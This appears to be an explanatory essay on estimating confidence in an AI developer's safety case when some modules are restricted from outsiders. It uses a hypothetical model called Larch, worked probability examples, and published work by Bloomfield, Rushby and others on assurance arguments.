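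The bound holds however the doubts are related, which suits hidden modules because an outsider can't see which components or data they share. But it can overstate the chance that something in the argument fails. For the cautious reader, that chance is about 0.39 if the five failures are independent, and could be as low as 0.20 if they always occur together. The sum is exact only when no two of the failures can happen together, although *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes it as exact when the doubts are independent.

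That paper applies the sum to part of a case about cyberattacks, which claims that a developer would take its AI system offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. This part has seven components, and a reader who wants to be 95% confident in the conclusion has to be about 99.3% confident in each. The paper also tries lower, illustrative figures, which come to 48% that staff detect the attack in time, 81% that they then revise the safety case in time, and 56% that they then switch the system off in time. Here the sum guarantees no confidence at all. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, point out that each of these figures already assumes success at the step before, so the right answer is

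0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.22.

The sum of the doubts is a good guide when each doubt is small. Readers without access to a restricted module are likely to have several large doubts, which makes the sum a poor guide for them.

### Checking some of the evidence

Suppose the Safeguards module cites 60 items of evidence and an independent reader has no time to open them all. She picks some at random and checks whether each is what the module says it is. If six are misdescribed, the chance that a check of ten misses all six is

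(54 × 53 × … × 45) / (60 × 59 × … × 51) ≈ 0.32.

The table gives the chance that she finds nothing wrong.

| Items misdescribed, out of 60 | She checks 10 | She checks 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 58% |
| 6 | 32% | 3% |
| 15 | 4% | Less than 0.1% |

A random check is good at exposing widespread carelessness or dishonesty. If ten randomly chosen items all pass, it would be surprising for a quarter of the module to be wrong, but a tenth of it easily could be.

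Random sampling is bad at finding a single error, even one that makes a claim false. For example, a mistake in the timing records for the quickest family of methods could make the Safeguards claim false, and a random check of ten of the 60 items would miss it five times out of six. The reader should therefore check every item where one error could make a claim false, and sample only the rest. If there are five such items, she can check those and 20 of the other 55. If six of the 55 are misdescribed, she would miss all six about 6% of the time, compared with 3% if she had picked all 25 items at random. That small increase in risk is worth accepting because she will have checked the five items that matter most.

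Even a full check of the descriptions can't remove the doubt about methods that the red team never tried.

### What a reader's approval is worth

Suppose an outsider is 80% sure that a restricted module is sound, and then learns that an independent reader has approved it. The reader approves 95% of sound modules. How far the outsider should change her mind depends on how often the reader also approves flawed ones. If flawed modules pass 30% of the time, her belief rises to

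(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30) ≈ 0.93.

If they pass 70% of the time, it rises only to 0.84.

If a module counts as sound when its claim is true, these figures can go directly into the sum for Larch. When strict readers approve both restricted modules, the cautious reader's doubt in each falls from 0.20 to about 0.07, and her bound on the top claim falls from 0.45 to 0.20. When lenient readers approve them, the bound falls only to 0.36. For her bound to fall to the developer's 0.10, readers would have to approve flawed modules no more than about one time in ten.

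A strict reader's refusal would also lower the outsider's belief more, from 80% to 22%, compared with 40% after a lenient reader's refusal. A developer that knows its module is sound has good reason to choose the strict reader, since both readers are equally likely to approve the module and the strict reader's approval would raise the outsider's belief more.

A second strict reader who also approves would raise confidence from 93% to 98% if her mistakes are independent of the first reader's. If she would miss exactly the same flaws, confidence would stay at 93%. Both of Larch's outside readers have run red-team exercises, so they probably miss some of the same flaws. Adding a statistician might therefore raise confidence more than adding a third red-teamer would.

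The rate at which flawed modules pass is the hardest of these inputs to estimate, because many flaws never come to light. One way is to plant errors in practice modules and count how many a reader catches. Catching seven of ten would suggest a pass rate of about 30%, though ten errors is a small sample and real flaws may be harder to spot than planted ones.

### The dispute over numbers

Bloomfield and Rushby give one historical example for using numbers and one against. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, and a number might have prevented the confusion. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about how the rocket's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

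The result also depends heavily on the formula. Bloomfield and Rushby take three claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and get very different answers for different ways in which the claims might support a conclusion:

| How the three claims support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All are needed, and nobody knows how the doubts are related | At least 0.55 |
| All are needed, and they are independent | 0.61 |
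| All are needed, and the truth of one makes the next more likely | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risks | 0.85 |
| Each covers all the risks, and they fail independently | 0.997 |

A developer could make its case look stronger by choosing a formula that doesn't fit its argument. If it averaged the cautious reader's confidence in Larch's four claims, it would get 0.89. But the top claim needs all four to be true, and summing the reader's doubts about them guarantees a confidence of only 0.55.

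Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and, as Bloomfield and Rushby report, found that all of them could give implausible results. With one method, cutting confidence that a list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from about 90% to 86%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after people have judged the argument logically sound and dealt with the objections to it, by which point anyone following their approach would have rejected the list of hazards.

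This is a good defence for a developer, who can see the whole argument. An outsider can't tell whether a hidden module is sound or which objections it answers, so under Bloomfield and Rushby's own rules she isn't ready to calculate confidence. They do allow an argument to use a separately assessed case as a single confidence figure, "like a subroutine". A restricted module could enter the public argument this way, but the figure should come from an independent reader who has made those checks.

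Bloomfield and Rushby have also become less keen on the sum of doubts. They earlier advised using probabilities mainly for less critical systems, which do not include those that could cause catastrophic harm. They now advise against the sum for general use because it gives very low confidence at the top of a large argument and barely reflects how the argument works. They keep it as a supplement that can show where to investigate further.

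The figure for the inference is open to a different objection. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, wrote that he knew of no rigorous way to measure the doubt in a reasoning step that falls short of proof. He would prefer to reword the claims until the conclusion does follow. Outsiders can do this for Larch's case because all the wording is public, and it could reduce the 0.02 to almost nothing.

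The six reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case decided against publishing point estimates and instead used five grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they explain that the likelihoods they would have needed were "highly subjective" and that the items of evidence overlapped. The main disputes were also about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use, and a more precise total would not have settled either. The two who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". They still suggest asking the developer how confident it is in the top claim.

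People who work on assurance cases tend to share these reservations. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) found practitioners sceptical that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number". The paper also describes a simpler measure, which counts how many of the objections to a case its writers have resolved. Larch's developer could announce that it had resolved 38 of 40 objections to the Safeguards module. But as Rushby notes, anyone can inflate such a count by raising many similar objections that are easy to answer. An outsider would not know whether the 38 were trivial, or whether either of the other two was fatal.

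### What the sums still show

The ranking of doubts is often more reliable than their estimated sizes. Suppose nobody posts a working bypass for Larch for a year. The cautious reader lowers her doubt in Safeguards to 0.10 but leaves Monitoring at 0.20, because outsiders can't test that module without permission. A strict reader's approval would then remove about 0.13 of doubt from Monitoring and 0.07 from Safeguards. If only one module can have an independent reader this quarter, it should be Monitoring. Monitoring would still come first if both doubts were half as large.

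The sums can also show how much doubt is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby combine the risk if an argument is right with the risk if it is wrong:

R = (1 − d) × R(right) + d × R(wrong).

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that Larch's added harm is at most 0.6L if the argument is right, where L is the yearly limit in the developer's policy. If the argument is wrong, take the harm to be 6L, as if the safeguards had failed completely. The developer's own doubt of 0.10 then gives

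0.90 × 0.6L + 0.10 × 6L = 1.14L,

which is over the limit. The cautious reader's 0.45 gives about 3L. To stay within the limit, doubt in the whole argument would have to be below about 0.07. Since these doubts are upper bounds, the true risk may be lower, but the calculation shows that persuading readers to trust the hidden modules is only one way to justify the release. The developer could also reduce the harm that would follow if those modules were wrong.

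### Adding a public line of argument

If readers can't inspect one line of argument, the developer can offer another that doesn't depend on it. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. If nobody knows whether they are independent, confidence stays at 95%, the larger of the two.

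Bloomfield and Rushby also consider someone who is 90% sure that the methods are independent. They multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%, which is less than testing gives alone. The figure is so low because their formula gives no credit at all if independence fails. It would be fairer to fall back on testing in that case, assuming that confidence in the tests is unaffected:

0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 ≈ 0.99.

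For Larch, the developer might retrain the model so that it can no longer help with one stage that every attack on a water or power supply requires and that novices can't manage alone. It could publish its tests of that stage, since attackers learn little from evidence of what a model cannot do. This new line of argument would need neither restricted module. Both lines of argument would still depend on Coverage, because an overlooked type of attack might not require that stage.

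Suppose the cautious reader's doubt in the new line, apart from Coverage, is 0.20. Her doubt in the original line, apart from Coverage, is 0.44. The top claim is then false only if Coverage fails or both lines do. If the lines fail independently, her doubt is at most

0.01 + 0.44 × 0.20 ≈ 0.10.

If she knows nothing about how they are related, it is at most 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21. This is almost as good as having strict readers approve both restricted modules, without anyone having to open either.

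A weaker public line is less certain to help. If her doubt in it were 0.60, the bound would fall from 0.45 to about 0.27 assuming independence, but would stay at 0.45 without that assumption. A public line stronger than the restricted one is therefore worth adding even if the two might share a flaw, while a weaker one is worth adding only if someone can show that it would fail for different reasons. Showing this may take a reader with access, because the shared flaw could be inside the restricted modules. The developer also has to consider what honest users would lose from the retraining. If Larch can't help with one stage of an attack, it may be less useful to the engineers who defend against such attacks.
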